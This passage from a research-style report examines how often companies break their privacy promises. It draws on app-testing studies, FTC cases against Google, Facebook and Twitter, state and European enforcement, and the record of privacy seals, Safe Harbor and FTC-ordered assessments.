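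Zimmeck and colleagues met this problem in practice. They checked their software's results by hand for 100 apps, though they could not settle every case. Undisclosed access to device identifiers by third parties was common, occurring in 58 of 79 apps. Their published percentages imply that the software flagged 52 apps, 50 of them correctly. Undisclosed access to phone numbers by third parties was rare, occurring in three of 83 apps. The software flagged seven apps, two of them correctly. Among apps without undisclosed access, it wrongly flagged a smaller share for phone numbers (5 of 80) than for device identifiers (2 of 21), but there were many more such apps for phone numbers.

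A researcher who knows the test's error rates can correct for them. If *p* is the true share of apps in breach, *d* the chance of catching a breach and *a* the chance of flagging an innocent app, the share of apps flagged is

*r* = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *a*

and therefore

*p* = (*r* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

With *r* at 6.7%, *d* at 90% and *a* at 5%, this gives the correct answer of 2%. But using a false-alarm rate of 6% instead of 5% would lower the estimated share of apps in breach to 0.8%. When breaches are rare, a small error about the test's accuracy can cause a large proportional error in the estimate.

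Checking the flagged cases by hand is a simpler remedy. If the check on PoliCheck's denials is representative, 35 in 38 are real, and the share of apps that contradicted their policies falls from 5.2% to about 4.8%. The correction for omissions would be larger. Neither correction accounts for breaches that the test missed.

### Careless and deliberate mismatches

Some developers misrepresent their products on purpose and others have never found out what their products do, and a mismatch does not show which happened. The difference matters for prediction because the cost-benefit account of promise-breaking assumes that someone made a choice.

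Some of the P3P errors seem accidental and others deliberate. Some sites had typed "OPT" where the standard required "OTP", which looks like an accident. But Amazon's summary consisted of the single code "AMZN", which was not in the standard, and an earlier version of Facebook's consisted of "HONK". Internet Explorer's default settings let cookies through with 98% of the invalid summaries. Leon and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from administrators who wanted to avoid the browser's filter and did not consider whether their summaries were accurate.

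Many administrators may not have seen this as deception. Microsoft's support site recommended an invalid summary as a workaround for a fault in how the browser handled some pages, and 2,756 sites in the sample used it. Administrators who pasted it in without reading the standard may only have wanted their cookies accepted.

App developers' mistakes often involve other companies' code. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) compared what developers said about their practices with their Google labels. On data sharing, 42% were inconsistent. The developer of a game with over 100 million downloads said that the advertising code inside it collected or shared data, "Not the app itself", but the label declared neither. Another developer had left a box unchecked, so the form was incomplete. These developers were willing to describe practices that their labels omitted, which suggests they weren't trying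 to hide them.

Developers also copy code from other apps without adopting the protections or disclosures that went with it, as *Which Code Statements Implement Privacy Behaviors in Android Applications?* (2025) notes. Some advertising systems choose the recipient of a user's data while the app is running, so the developer may be unable to list the recipients in advance. Reyes and colleagues suspect that many of the violations they found were unintentional for reasons like these. They cite a developer that set Facebook's software to apply the children's privacy rules in one princess game but not in another.

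Over-reporting is further evidence of carelessness, because a developer gains little by claiming to collect data that it does not collect. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* found that 11% of labels over-reported, for example by declaring every type of data on the form. But 13% under-reported, which carelessness and self-interest can often both produce. Developers can earn more from advertising if they leave tracking switched on, so they have little reason to find out what their apps send.

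### Why there is no single breach rate

The table sets the main results beside what the researchers counted and the kind of obligation at stake.

| Study | Sample | What counted as a mismatch | Rate | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* | 2,187 Android apps with policies | App sent a type of data missing from its policy | 22% | Duty to disclose |
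| Andow and colleagues | 13,796 Android apps that sent data | Policy omitted or denied a transmission | 42.4% | Duty to disclose, or promise |
| Andow and colleagues | Same apps | Policy denied a transmission | 5.2% | Promise |
| Zimmeck and colleagues | 1,035,853 Android apps | Code accessed location without disclosure | 12.1% | Duty to disclose |
| Reyes and colleagues | 5,855 children's apps | Potential violation of children's privacy law | 57% | Law |
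| Koch and colleagues, cited in *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* | 1,687 iPhone apps | App sent data missing from its label | 16% | Store rule |
| Arkalakis and colleagues, cited in *PrivPRISM* | Nearly 5,000 Android apps | Label misrepresented data practices | 81% | Store rule |
| Bouhoula and colleagues | Sites offering refusal, among 97,000 | Site probably collected data after refusal | 65.4% | Law and implied promise |
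| Leon and colleagues | 33,139 websites | Machine-readable summary contained an error | 34% | Voluntary standard |

Averaging these rates would be meaningless, because even a single set of apps can yield very different figures depending on the method. When Andow and colleagues reran their analysis without considering who received the data, the software wrongly approved transmissions in 38.4% of the apps. It accepted a transfer to an advertiser if the policy covered collection by the developer.

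The products in a sample are not independent either. Of 644 book and reference apps that had policies and accessed location through mobile phone masts, Zimmeck and colleagues traced 146 to what appeared to be a single developer. If that developer fixed its policy, the group's mismatch rate could fall sharply. The samples also favour Android because researchers have better tools for it, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field. A mismatch rate based mostly on small Android developers may be a poor guide to a large company with a legal department.

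Some studies also measure compliance with the law, which is different from keeping a promise. Li, Qiu and colleagues found violations of European consent rules in 94.1% of 3,598 web forms (*Breaking the Illusion*, 2025). The violations included failing to explain how to withdraw consent, which breaks a rule without contradicting anything the company has said. Dimova and colleagues found that compliance with the requirement for a reject button rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. A site without the button may be breaking the law, but it has made no promise about refusals. Offering the button implies such a promise, so a site that then ignores refusals has broken it and also has a legal problem.

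The results for explicit denials come closest to a breach rate for voluntary promises. Andow and colleagues found 4,299 apps whose policies contained at least one denial, meaning a promise not to collect or share some kind of data. During the test, 719 of these apps, or about 17%, did something that their policies denied. Adjusting for the hand check would lower this to roughly 15%.

The true rate could be higher, because the test could not detect data that companies shared from their own servers. It could also be lower, because the 23,488 apps that sent no tracked data probably include some whose developers promised to collect nothing and kept their word. The meaning of the promises is also disputed. Many of the contradictions involved a denial that third parties collected "personally identifiable information". The researchers counted device identifiers as such information, but the games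 company Atari, for example, did not. Whether Atari's policy was false depends on how a reasonable user would have understood the phrase, which recordings of network traffic cannot show.

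## What privacy enforcement detected and changed

Regulators can learn things that recordings of network traffic cannot show. The FTC can demand a company's internal documents, question its employees and decide how a reasonable user would have understood a phrase. Its cases are therefore good evidence of how particular companies broke their privacy promises and what happened to those companies afterwards.

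The FTC's cases cannot show how often companies break their privacy promises, because the FTC chooses which companies to pursue. An FTC staff member told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the FTC has no formal written criteria for assessing cases but considers how widely a company affects consumers' privacy. According to GAO's *Internet Privacy* (2019), consumer groups complained that the FTC investigates only a small share of violations, or acts only on the most outrageous cases that it can win. GAO counted 101 FTC internet privacy actions in ten years. Andow and colleagues tested only Android apps, yet found 719 that contradicted their own privacy policies.

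### The number of cases

By May 2011 the FTC had brought 32 legal actions over privacy and data security, according to its *Making Sure Companies Keep Their Privacy Promises to Consumers*. GAO's list has 101 actions from July 2008 to June 2018. MLex's *FTC privacy enforcement focuses on deception, not unfairness* (2019) counts only the 95 cases under the FTC Act, which matches GAO's list without six cases that rested solely on the children's privacy law. The FTC alleged deception in 89 of GAO's 101 cases, sometimes alongside other charges. It relied on unfairness alone in only four. An unfairness charge requires substantial injury to consumers but no false statement.

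The number of cases per year ranged from five in 2010 and 2016 to 23 in 2015. The 2015 peak came largely from 15 settlements with companies that had falsely claimed to take part in an international privacy programme. Over the decade, 42 of the 101 cases were of this kind. The mix of cases partly reflects what was easy to prove, because investigators could check such a claim against a public list, whereas a case about hidden data sharing might take years.

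Penalties were uncommon. In 69 of the 101 cases, GAO's table lists no fine, no payment to consumers and no outside audit. The FTC generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a first violation of the FTC Act, though it can if a company violates an order or the children's privacy law. Fifteen companies paid $12.7 million in total under the children's law. GAO lists another $136.1 million in penalties for violating orders and in payments meant for consumers, but $104.5 million of that came from one judgment that the FTC suspended because the defendants could not pay.

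The FTC's own totals are lower because it classifies cases differently and counts children's cases separately. It reported 80 general privacy cases by the end of 2019 and 97 by the end of 2023 (*2023 Privacy and Data Security Update*, 2024). If the definition stayed the same, the agency brought about four a year in that period. It had also brought more than 90 data security actions by February 2026, according to Freeman and Bowling's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026).

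### Google

In February 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network built into Gmail. Google had promised Gmail users that it would use their information only to provide email, and the FTC (2012) said it broke that promise. Buzz could also publicly reveal whom a user emailed most. The advocacy group EPIC complained to the FTC, which announced charges and a settlement in March 2011 and finalised the order that October. Google paid no fine, but it agreed not to misrepresent its privacy practices and to undergo outside audits for 20 years (EPIC, *FTC Fines Google $22.5 Million for Privacy Violations*, 2012).

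Four months later Google was in trouble again, this time for placing tracking cookies in Apple's Safari browser after telling users that the default settings would block them. Safari made an exception for websites a user interacted with, and Google's code exploited this by submitting an invisible form. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher, discovered the practice, and the security consultant Ashkan Soltani confirmed it. Google stopped immediately after *The Wall Street Journal* disclosed it in February 2012, according to Stanford CIS's *FTC Dings Google $22.5M in Safari Cookie Flap*.

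In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained for a violation of one of its orders. A court approved the settlement in November, over the objections of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. Google did not admit wrongdoing. The penalty was equal to about four hours of Google's revenue, which had been $12.21 billion in its most recent quarter at the time, according to a Reuters report summarised by Datamation.

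### Facebook

Facebook told users that they could keep information private, then repeatedly allowed others to see it. In December 2009, for example, it made friend lists public even if users had hidden them. Privacy groups complained that month. The FTC announced a settlement in November 2011 and finalised the order in July 2012. The order again required 20 years of audits and imposed no fine.

In the next case, a Facebook user could restrict posts to friends, but an app that one of those friends installed could still collect information about the user. In 2014 the academic Aleksandr Kogan used an app to gather data on millions of people for Cambridge Analytica, a company that profiled voters. *The Guardian* reported on the scheme in December 2015. It drew much wider attention in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, described it to journalists. The FTC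 then announced that it was investigating Facebook.

In July 2019 the FTC and the Justice Department announced a $5 billion settlement with Facebook. They alleged that the company had violated the 2012 order by misrepresenting how much control users had over their information and by failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme (FTC, 2020). Facebook had also targeted advertisements at users with phone numbers they had supplied for account security, without telling them. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The settlement came five years after Kogan's app collected the data.

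The dispute continued after the company renamed itself Meta. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had violated the revised order too, partly by misleading parents about whom their children could contact through its Messenger Kids app. The FTC wanted to stop Meta from using minors' data to target advertisements, and from launching any product until an outside assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses. Meta argued that the FTC could not rewrite the settlement through its own proceeding. The Record reported that a judge refused Meta's request to halt the proceeding, but an appeals court revived its challenge in May 2025, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. In late 2026 Meta's lawyers were still contesting the FTC's authority in the lower court, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.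 More than three years after the FTC made its allegations, nobody had ruled on whether they were true.

### Twitter

Twitter had promised to protect private information from unauthorised access, but intruders gained administrative control of its systems twice in 2009. It settled the resulting FTC case, its first, in June 2010, and the order took effect in March 2011. Twitter paid no fine and agreed not to mislead users about how it protected their information.

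From 2013 to 2019 Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target advertisements. More than 140 million people supplied them. Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019 and called it inadvertent. In May 2022, nine years after the practice began, the company agreed to pay $150 million for violating the 2011 order. That was about 3% of its 2021 revenue.

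Three months later, Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, alleged that the company had never complied with the 2011 order. If he is right, 11 years of supervision either missed the problem or failed to correct it.

Facebook and Twitter both misused phone numbers that people had supplied for security, but outsiders exposed only Facebook's practice. In 2018 academic researchers showed that advertisers could reach Facebook users through these numbers. They could test this from outside because Facebook's advertising tools let them check whether a number they had supplied only for security could be used to target ads.

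### How the breaches came to light

The table shows how the conduct behind some prominent cases became known, and how long the FTC then took to announce a settlement.

| Case | Who or what exposed it | Time from exposure to settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Buzz | Users at launch, and a complaint by EPIC | 13 months |
| Google, Safari cookies | A researcher, then a newspaper | 6 months |
| Facebook, Cambridge Analytica | Newspapers and a whistleblower | 43 months from the first report |
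| Twitter, account security | Intruders | 17 months |
| Twitter, phone numbers | The company's own disclosure | 31 months |
| Flo Health, fertility data sent to Facebook and others | A newspaper | 23 months |
| Avast, sale of browsing histories | Journalists | 49 months |
| General Motors, sale of driving data | A newspaper | 10 months |

The table probably overstates the role of journalists because these eight cases are well known. The many companies that falsely claimed membership of a privacy programme rarely made headlines. Still, the FTC was not the first to expose the conduct in any of the eight.

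The FTC had few people to look for breaches. In 2020 its privacy division had 40 to 45 employees, while the data protection authorities had about 700 in the United Kingdom and 180 in Ireland. Those authorities also supervise public bodies, however. The FTC told Congress that with more money it would consider creating a unit to monitor markets, review referrals from researchers and develop ideas for cases.

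A regulator may not learn of a data theft even while it is investigating the company. In August 2017, Uber settled FTC charges over its promise that it closely monitored employees' access to customers' data. That November, it admitted that hackers had stolen data from it in 2016, while the FTC was investigating an earlier theft. The FTC then reopened the settlement.

The type of breach affects who can find it. Mayer could observe Google's cookies from his own browser, but no outsider could have seen what Cambridge Analytica did with its copy of the data. That became known through someone who had worked there. Breaches that leave no trace outside a company may never become known unless an insider talks, an intruder gets in or the company admits them. The enforcement record contains few such breaches, possibly only because they are hard to find.

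### Rewriting a promise after collecting the data

A company that wants to break a privacy promise could change the promise first. The FTC limited this tactic in 2004, in a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme. Gateway had promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, and a few months later it revised its policy to allow this.

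The FTC charged that Gateway's rentals of customer information before the revision were deceptive because they contradicted the policy then in force. It also charged that Gateway acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information it had collected under the old one. Gateway agreed not to apply material policy changes retroactively unless customers opted in, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The FTC later brought the same charge over Facebook's 2009 changes, and Solove and Hartzog list retroactive changes as a distinct type of unfair practice.

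Under the rule, a promise continues to cover the data collected while it was in force. Suppose a shop collects 100,000 customers' addresses under a promise never to sell them, then drops the promise and collects 50,000 more. It may sell the 50,000 new addresses, but it needs permission from the first 100,000 customers to sell theirs. The rule protects people who relied on the earlier promise, but a company can still make a weaker one to later customers.

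In February 2024 the FTC warned companies against quietly changing their terms so they could use existing customer data for AI tools. Freeman and Bowling note that the agency has since withdrawn much of the guidance it published in that period.

### The incentive to be vague

MLex argues that the FTC's reliance on deception charges encourages companies to write vaguer privacy policies. Its example is Nomi Technologies, whose sensors tracked shoppers' phones through stores. Nomi falsely promised that shoppers could opt out in the stores. In 2015, the FTC charged Nomi over that promise but did not challenge the tracking. If Nomi had not made the promise, it could have tracked shoppers the same way without facing that charge.

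FTC lawyers had practical reasons to prefer deception claims to unfairness claims. To prove unfairness, they had to show that a practice's injuries to consumers outweighed its benefits, and the agency's economists often doubted that a loss of privacy had a measurable value. It was easier to prove that a company had made a false statement that affected consumers' choices.

The app tests showed that privacy policies are vague, but that does not prove that FTC enforcement made them so. Companies also use broad wording to keep their options open or to avoid updating a policy every time they change suppliers. An academic interviewed by GAO suggested that clarity could put a company at a competitive disadvantage.

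Vague wording makes a case harder to bring but does not rule it out, because omissions and fine print can also deceive. In 2009 the FTC charged the retailer Sears with inadequately disclosing how much its software tracked people, even though a long licence agreement described the tracking.

### Did enforcement deter anyone?

A company's first deception case usually brought no civil penalty, however likely the FTC was to act. The company still faced legal costs, bad publicity and perhaps 20 years of audits, but GAO found audits in only 14 of the 101 cases. The Supreme Court weakened the threat further in 2021, ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its main route to the courts to recover money for consumers. The FTC still obtained $16.5 million from Avast in 2024 by other means.

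An order should deter a second breach more effectively, because the FTC can fine a company for violating it. But of the first four companies on GAO's list to accept 20 years of audits (Google, Upromise, Facebook and Myspace), three later paid penalties for violating their orders. Upromise, a college savings service, paid $500,000 in 2017 for continuing to mislead people about what its software collected. Four companies are too few to give a reliable rate of repeat breaches, and companies under order receive closer scrutiny than others.

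A fine can be small relative to a company's revenue and still exceed what the company gained from the breach. Google's $22.5 million penalty equaled four hours of its revenue, but it would still have made the Safari cookies unprofitable if they had earned Google only $10 million. Google's actual gain is unknown, as are Facebook's and Twitter's gains from the conduct in their cases. Delay also matters, because a company that expects to pay nine years later can use the money in the meantime, and the managers responsible may have left by then.

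Some industry representatives told GAO that FTC enforcement was effective and called long audits a powerful tool. All the former FTC commissioners GAO interviewed preferred combining enforcement with regulations, and some former officials objected that the FTC acted only after the harm had occurred. These are informed opinions, but nobody has compared similar companies with and without the threat of enforcement.

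Solove and Hartzog view the cases' achievements more favourably. They argue that FTC settlements work like common law, the rules that judges build case by case. Hardly any of the cases reached a judge, but privacy officers and lawyers study the settlements to learn what the FTC will accept. Over time the settlements became more specific and turned common industry practices into expected standards, including some that applied whatever a company had promised. *What FTC Enforcement Actions Teach Us* (Fazlioglu, 2018) is an example of this reading. It was written for an association of privacy professionals and draws lessons about reasonable practice from the failures the FTC had alleged.

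Courts have given this view mixed support. When the FTC sued the hotel company Wyndham over three data breaches, business groups objected that companies could not know the standards until they were under investigation. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2015, holding that the law, together with the FTC's guidance and earlier complaints, had given Wyndham fair notice. But in 2018 another appeals court threw out an order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to create a reasonable security programme. The order did not prohibit any specific practice, so a court would have struggled to decide whether LabMD had complied.

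The common-law argument and the complaint about weak penalties can both be right. A company with a legal department can learn from other companies' settlements, revise its policy and set up a privacy programme even if it expects no fine. A small app developer has probably never read a settlement. A company that earns most of its revenue from personal data can do all the paperwork and still find it profitable to break its privacy promises. On this evidence, enforcement probably changed how companies wrote policies and organised compliance more than it changed what the largest ones did with data.

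### What changed by 2026

Some FTC orders now restrict what companies may do with data instead of only requiring them to tell the truth about it. Angel's *From Privacy to the Data Economy* traces this shift through 112 FTC documents published between May 2018 and January 2025. The FTC's order against General Motors, finalised in January 2026, bars the company from sharing drivers' data with consumer reporting agencies for five years. Other orders have required companies to delete algorithms built with data they obtained improperly, which could cost more than a fine.

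The FTC's capacity and priorities have also changed. In spring 2026 only two of its five commissioner seats were filled, and it was concentrating on children's safety and exaggerated claims about AI products. Orders can also weaken, though in September 2026 a federal judge refused to approve an FTC settlement with TikTok that would have cancelled an earlier consent order, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

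States have taken on more privacy enforcement. Nineteen have passed comprehensive privacy laws, all in effect by January 2026. *U.S. Privacy Enforcement in 2025* (Francis, Hales and colleagues, 2026) counted 15 new public actions under these laws in 2025, compared with three in all previous years combined. Five of the 15 were lawsuits in which Texas accused television makers of other offences and gave formal warning of claims under its privacy law, but even the remaining ten would be a sharp increase.

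Several of these cases involve failures that researchers had also found in their tests. The publisher Healthline agreed to pay California $1.55 million after the state alleged that its cookie banner claimed to switch off advertising cookies but did not. Connecticut fined TicketNetwork $85,000, alleging that it had repeatedly told the state it had fixed problems when it had not. California also acted against the clothing retailer Todd Snyder, which had failed to monitor its privacy software and took 40 days to process opt-out requests. State law gave consumers a right to opt out whatever the retailer's policy said, so Todd Snyder could not have avoided the duty by writing a vaguer policy.

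Older consumer protection laws have produced much larger penalties. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, five times the FTC's 2019 penalty, in a case that grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Jurors had found nearly 44 million violations and concluded that the company misled users between 2010 and 2021 about who could see their data, according to *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion* (2026). The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for at most $3.4 billion. The penalty was not for broken privacy promises alone, because the state also accused Meta of lying about how it handled hate speech and misinformation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026).

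If it survives any appeal, the award greatly increases the penalty a company might expect for misleading users. It does not show that enforcement has become faster, since the misconduct the jury found had begun 16 years earlier. That misconduct continued for nine years after Facebook's first FTC order and for two years after the $5 billion settlement.

European regulators can fine a company for a first violation without proving that it broke a promise. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the fine can be up to 4% of the company's worldwide annual revenue. In September 2025 the French regulator CNIL fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million under separate cookie rules, partly because its website kept placing cookies after visitors had refused them. Even with these powers, regulators can still have trouble detecting violations. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission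 fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China. TikTok had told the inquiry that it did not store such data on Chinese servers, but corrected this in April 2025 after discovering that it had stored some there.

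## Privacy seals, registries and ordered audits

A regulator with limited staff cannot check every statement a company makes about its own servers. Private certifiers, trade groups and accounting firms have offered to do some of the checking. All have vouched for companies' handling of personal data, usually for a fee from the company under review.

The table compares five schemes as they worked in the years that the evidence covers.

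| Scheme | Who paid | What the reviewer inspected | How often | What followed a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | Certified company, up to $7,999 a year | Mainly the company's own answers, plus scans and some tests | Yearly, according to TRUSTe | Required changes; TRUSTe rarely revoked a seal |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | Certified company, up to $7,000 a year | Privacy policy, practices and record of complaints | On application, with later monitoring | Refusal or a dispute procedure |
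| Safe Harbor registry | Company, for any outside dispute service | Usually nothing, because companies certified themselves | Yearly self-certification | "Not current" on the list if the company failed to renew; occasionally an FTC case |
| Network Advertising Initiative | Member companies | Unknown; it promised audits but published none | Unknown | Complaints went to TRUSTe |
| FTC-ordered assessment | Company under the order | Controls chosen by the company's managers | Every two years | A report, after which the FTC could seek a penalty |

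### TRUSTe and BBBOnline

The two best-known web seals cost about the same, but one had much worse members. TRUSTe was a non-profit until 2008. BBBOnline belonged to the Council of Better Business Bureaus, whose local bureaus handle complaints about businesses. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) looked for both seals among about half a million of the most popular websites.

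Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software typed a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. By these and similar tests, 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe seals were untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of the sites without one and 1.0% of the sites with BBBOnline privacy seals (3 of 287).

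A seal should increase a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy sites. Edelman's counts imply that 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site could have been 97.5% confident that it was trustworthy before seeing the seal, but only 94.6% afterwards.

TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The good result for BBBOnline is less certain. If its members had been no better than other sites, about seven would have failed instead of three, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

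Neither percentage measures how often sites broke their privacy promises. One test address given to Maxmoolah.com, which offered "free" gifts and had a TRUSTe seal, received 485 messages a week. The site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it may have kept every promise it made. TRUSTe's rules did not limit the volume of email or prohibit advertising software. Many visitors probably thought the seal's standard was stricter than it was.

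BBBOnline was harder to join than TRUSTe. An applicant had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements, and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. BBBOnline then evaluated the applicant in detail against about three dozen rules, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves. The extra work slowed BBBOnline, and it built up a backlog. It reported only 631 certificates in total, compared with TRUSTe's 1,554 certified sites in January 2006, and stopped accepting applications in 2007.

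TRUSTe's membership also seems to have worsened as it grew. Edelman classed none of the 28 sites on its January 1998 list as untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 sites in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Those lists seem to include sites too obscure for the main sample, which would explain why the last figure is below the main sample's 5.4%. Edelman had no old test results, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

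TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site it certified had to change its policies, practices or website first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, and that two of the four certified sites Edelman had singled out were no longer members. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman replied that one of those two, Maxmoolah, had kept its certification for at least 13 months. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

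The point about required changes is reasonable, because Edelman compared certified sites with other sites, not with their own earlier behaviour, so the study could not detect whether TRUSTe had improved them. But TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and Edelman's study, and according to its own published reports, none required a member to change its operations or privacy statement.

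### The reviews TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe itself also promised to recertify every member each year. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), it skipped the annual review in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. The sites still displayed the seal. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had recertified companies whose privacy policies still described it as a non-profit, in some cases five years after it had become a for-profit business.

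According to SecurityWeek, TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said that the missed reviews involved customers with multi-year contracts and made up only 10% of the reviews due in that period. The FTC's case did not establish how thorough the completed reviews were, or whether the companies TRUSTe failed to review had broken their own privacy promises.

TRUSTe settled with the FTC in November 2014 without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $200,000, agreed not to misrepresent its certification process, and had to keep detailed records of its children's privacy programme for ten years. The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review, while a customer might pay TRUSTe thousands of dollars a year. Inside Privacy noted that the settlement imposed no consequences on the companies that had displayed the seals. The Center for Digital Democracy and other advocacy groups asked the FTC for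 stronger sanctions.

### Safe Harbor

Safe Harbor, the registry for American companies receiving European data, had seven privacy principles and required members to renew their certification each year. The Commerce Department listed companies without first assessing their policies. In October 2007 the department claimed that Europeans regarded the scheme as a "gold standard", but the European Commission's reviews in 2002 and 2004 had been much less favourable. The 2004 review found that fewer than half of the organisations posted policies reflecting all seven principles.

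Connolly (2008), in *The US Safe Harbor*, checked the whole Safe Harbor list as of 17 October 2008. It had 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 were current members after Connolly removed duplicates, irrelevant entries and organisations that had not renewed. Of these, 348 (31%) met the basic requirements of the one principle he tested, on enforcement and disputes. Connolly thought few of them would have passed a test of the other six principles.

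In 127 cases the organisation's policy did not mention Safe Harbor, and in another 279 it did not explain who would handle disputes. Connolly also excluded organisations for less serious failures: 107 had chosen an arbitration service that he considered too expensive for consumers, and 151 made people use a password or contact them to get the policy. Without those two tests, as many as 606 organisations (55%) might have passed. Even then, nearly half would have failed a check that anyone could do by reading their policies.

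Connolly also found 206 organisations that claimed on their websites to be Safe Harbor members when they were not. More than half of these claims were over a year out of date. Seal programmes had accredited 36 of the 206 as members, and TRUSTe had accredited 26 of those. TRUSTe said its annual reviews covered a company's registration with the Commerce Department, which it could have checked on the public list.

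Many of these companies may have just forgotten to renew. Eight years after the scheme began, Connolly saw no sign that American authorities had acted on any false claim. The FTC settled with six companies in 2009. All six had once been members in good standing but had let their certification lapse without removing the claim, according to Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*. Twelve more companies, including National Football League teams, settled in January 2014, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions* (2014). These cases began the long series of membership cases that inflated the FTC's privacy totals.

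The scheme seems to have improved a little. In 2013 the European Commission estimated that about 10% of companies claiming to meet the standards did so falsely, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Connolly's counts imply at least 16%, though the two estimates may not be comparable. Galexia, Connolly's consultancy, told the European Parliament that year that compliance and enforcement had improved somewhat, but non-compliance and false claims remained common.

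The European Union's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020. Both rulings mainly concerned surveillance by the US government, not companies' failure to keep their promises. Privacy Shield nevertheless dealt with some of the problems Connolly had found. The Commerce Department reviewed a company's application before listing it, removed companies that did not renew and searched for false claims of membership. Companies also had to offer individuals a free, independent way to resolve disputes. The Data Privacy Framework, which replaced Privacy Shield in 2023, keeps these requirements.

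Companies still certify themselves and may check their own compliance instead of hiring an outside reviewer. The Commerce Department can now catch a company that falsely claims to be on the list more easily than it can catch a listed company that ignores the principles.

### Industry programmes that faded

Trade groups set up several privacy programmes in the late 1990s, when Congress and the FTC were considering new rules. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011), a history written for the World Privacy Forum, traces what became of them. The Forum is an advocacy group that wanted consumers to have a formal role in any future scheme.

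Of the five industry programmes examined, three had closed by the end of 2007: the Individual Reference Services Group in 2001, the Privacy Leadership Initiative in 2002 and BBBOnline's privacy seal in 2007. The Online Privacy Alliance kept a website but showed little sign of activity after 2001. The Network Advertising Initiative, whose members tracked people across websites to target advertising, shrank from 12 companies to two by 2002.

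The Individual Reference Services Group said that a new financial privacy law had made its code unnecessary. Gellman and Dixon point out that the law had passed almost two years earlier and did not cover the group's members, because look-up services were not financial institutions. They cite reports from the time that the members no longer felt threatened by legislation and did not want to keep paying for the programme.

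Timing alone is weak evidence of a motive. The dot-com crash began in 2000, and some programmes may have closed because their members were short of money or had gone out of business. The Network Advertising Initiative provides better evidence because the FTC later took a renewed interest in its industry. Membership had fallen while regulators paid little attention, but several companies joined or announced that they would join in 2007, when the FTC scheduled a meeting on targeted advertising. The group published new principles in 2008. Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone had carried out the audits that the group's original principles required.

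Gellman and Dixon treat the disappearance of a programme as a failure, which is fair if its promises were meant to last. Their selection may make the record look worse than it was, because they left out TRUSTe, which survived, or better, because they could not count programmes that had vanished without a trace. BBBOnline complicates their account, because it did more checking than most and lasted about nine years. They suspect its strict requirements discouraged companies from joining.

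Programmes with government backing lasted longer. Safe Harbor was still running in 2011, and so was the certification scheme under the children's privacy law, whose members cannot weaken the rules. But certified children's apps did no better than others when researchers tested them.

### What an FTC assessor does

The FTC ordered Google and Facebook to undergo audits every two years for 20 years. Formally, these were assessments by an outside professional. In 2012 David Vladeck, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure the companies were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". According to *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018), the assessors did much less than that.

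The company being assessed hired and paid the assessor, usually an accounting or security firm. Its managers described the privacy programme in written claims, called management assertions, and selected the controls, which were procedures intended to deal with privacy risks. The assessor looked for evidence that these controls existed and worked. It might inspect documents, watch a procedure or interview employees. It then wrote an opinion for the FTC, and the public could obtain a redacted version.

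Accountants call this kind of review an attestation, which is technically a type of audit. But as IAPP explains, an ordinary audit measures a company against criteria fixed in advance, whereas these assessments certified that the company met a standard it had set for itself. Gray quotes a security expert who says that under a similar certification, the company "gets to design their own high-jump bar".

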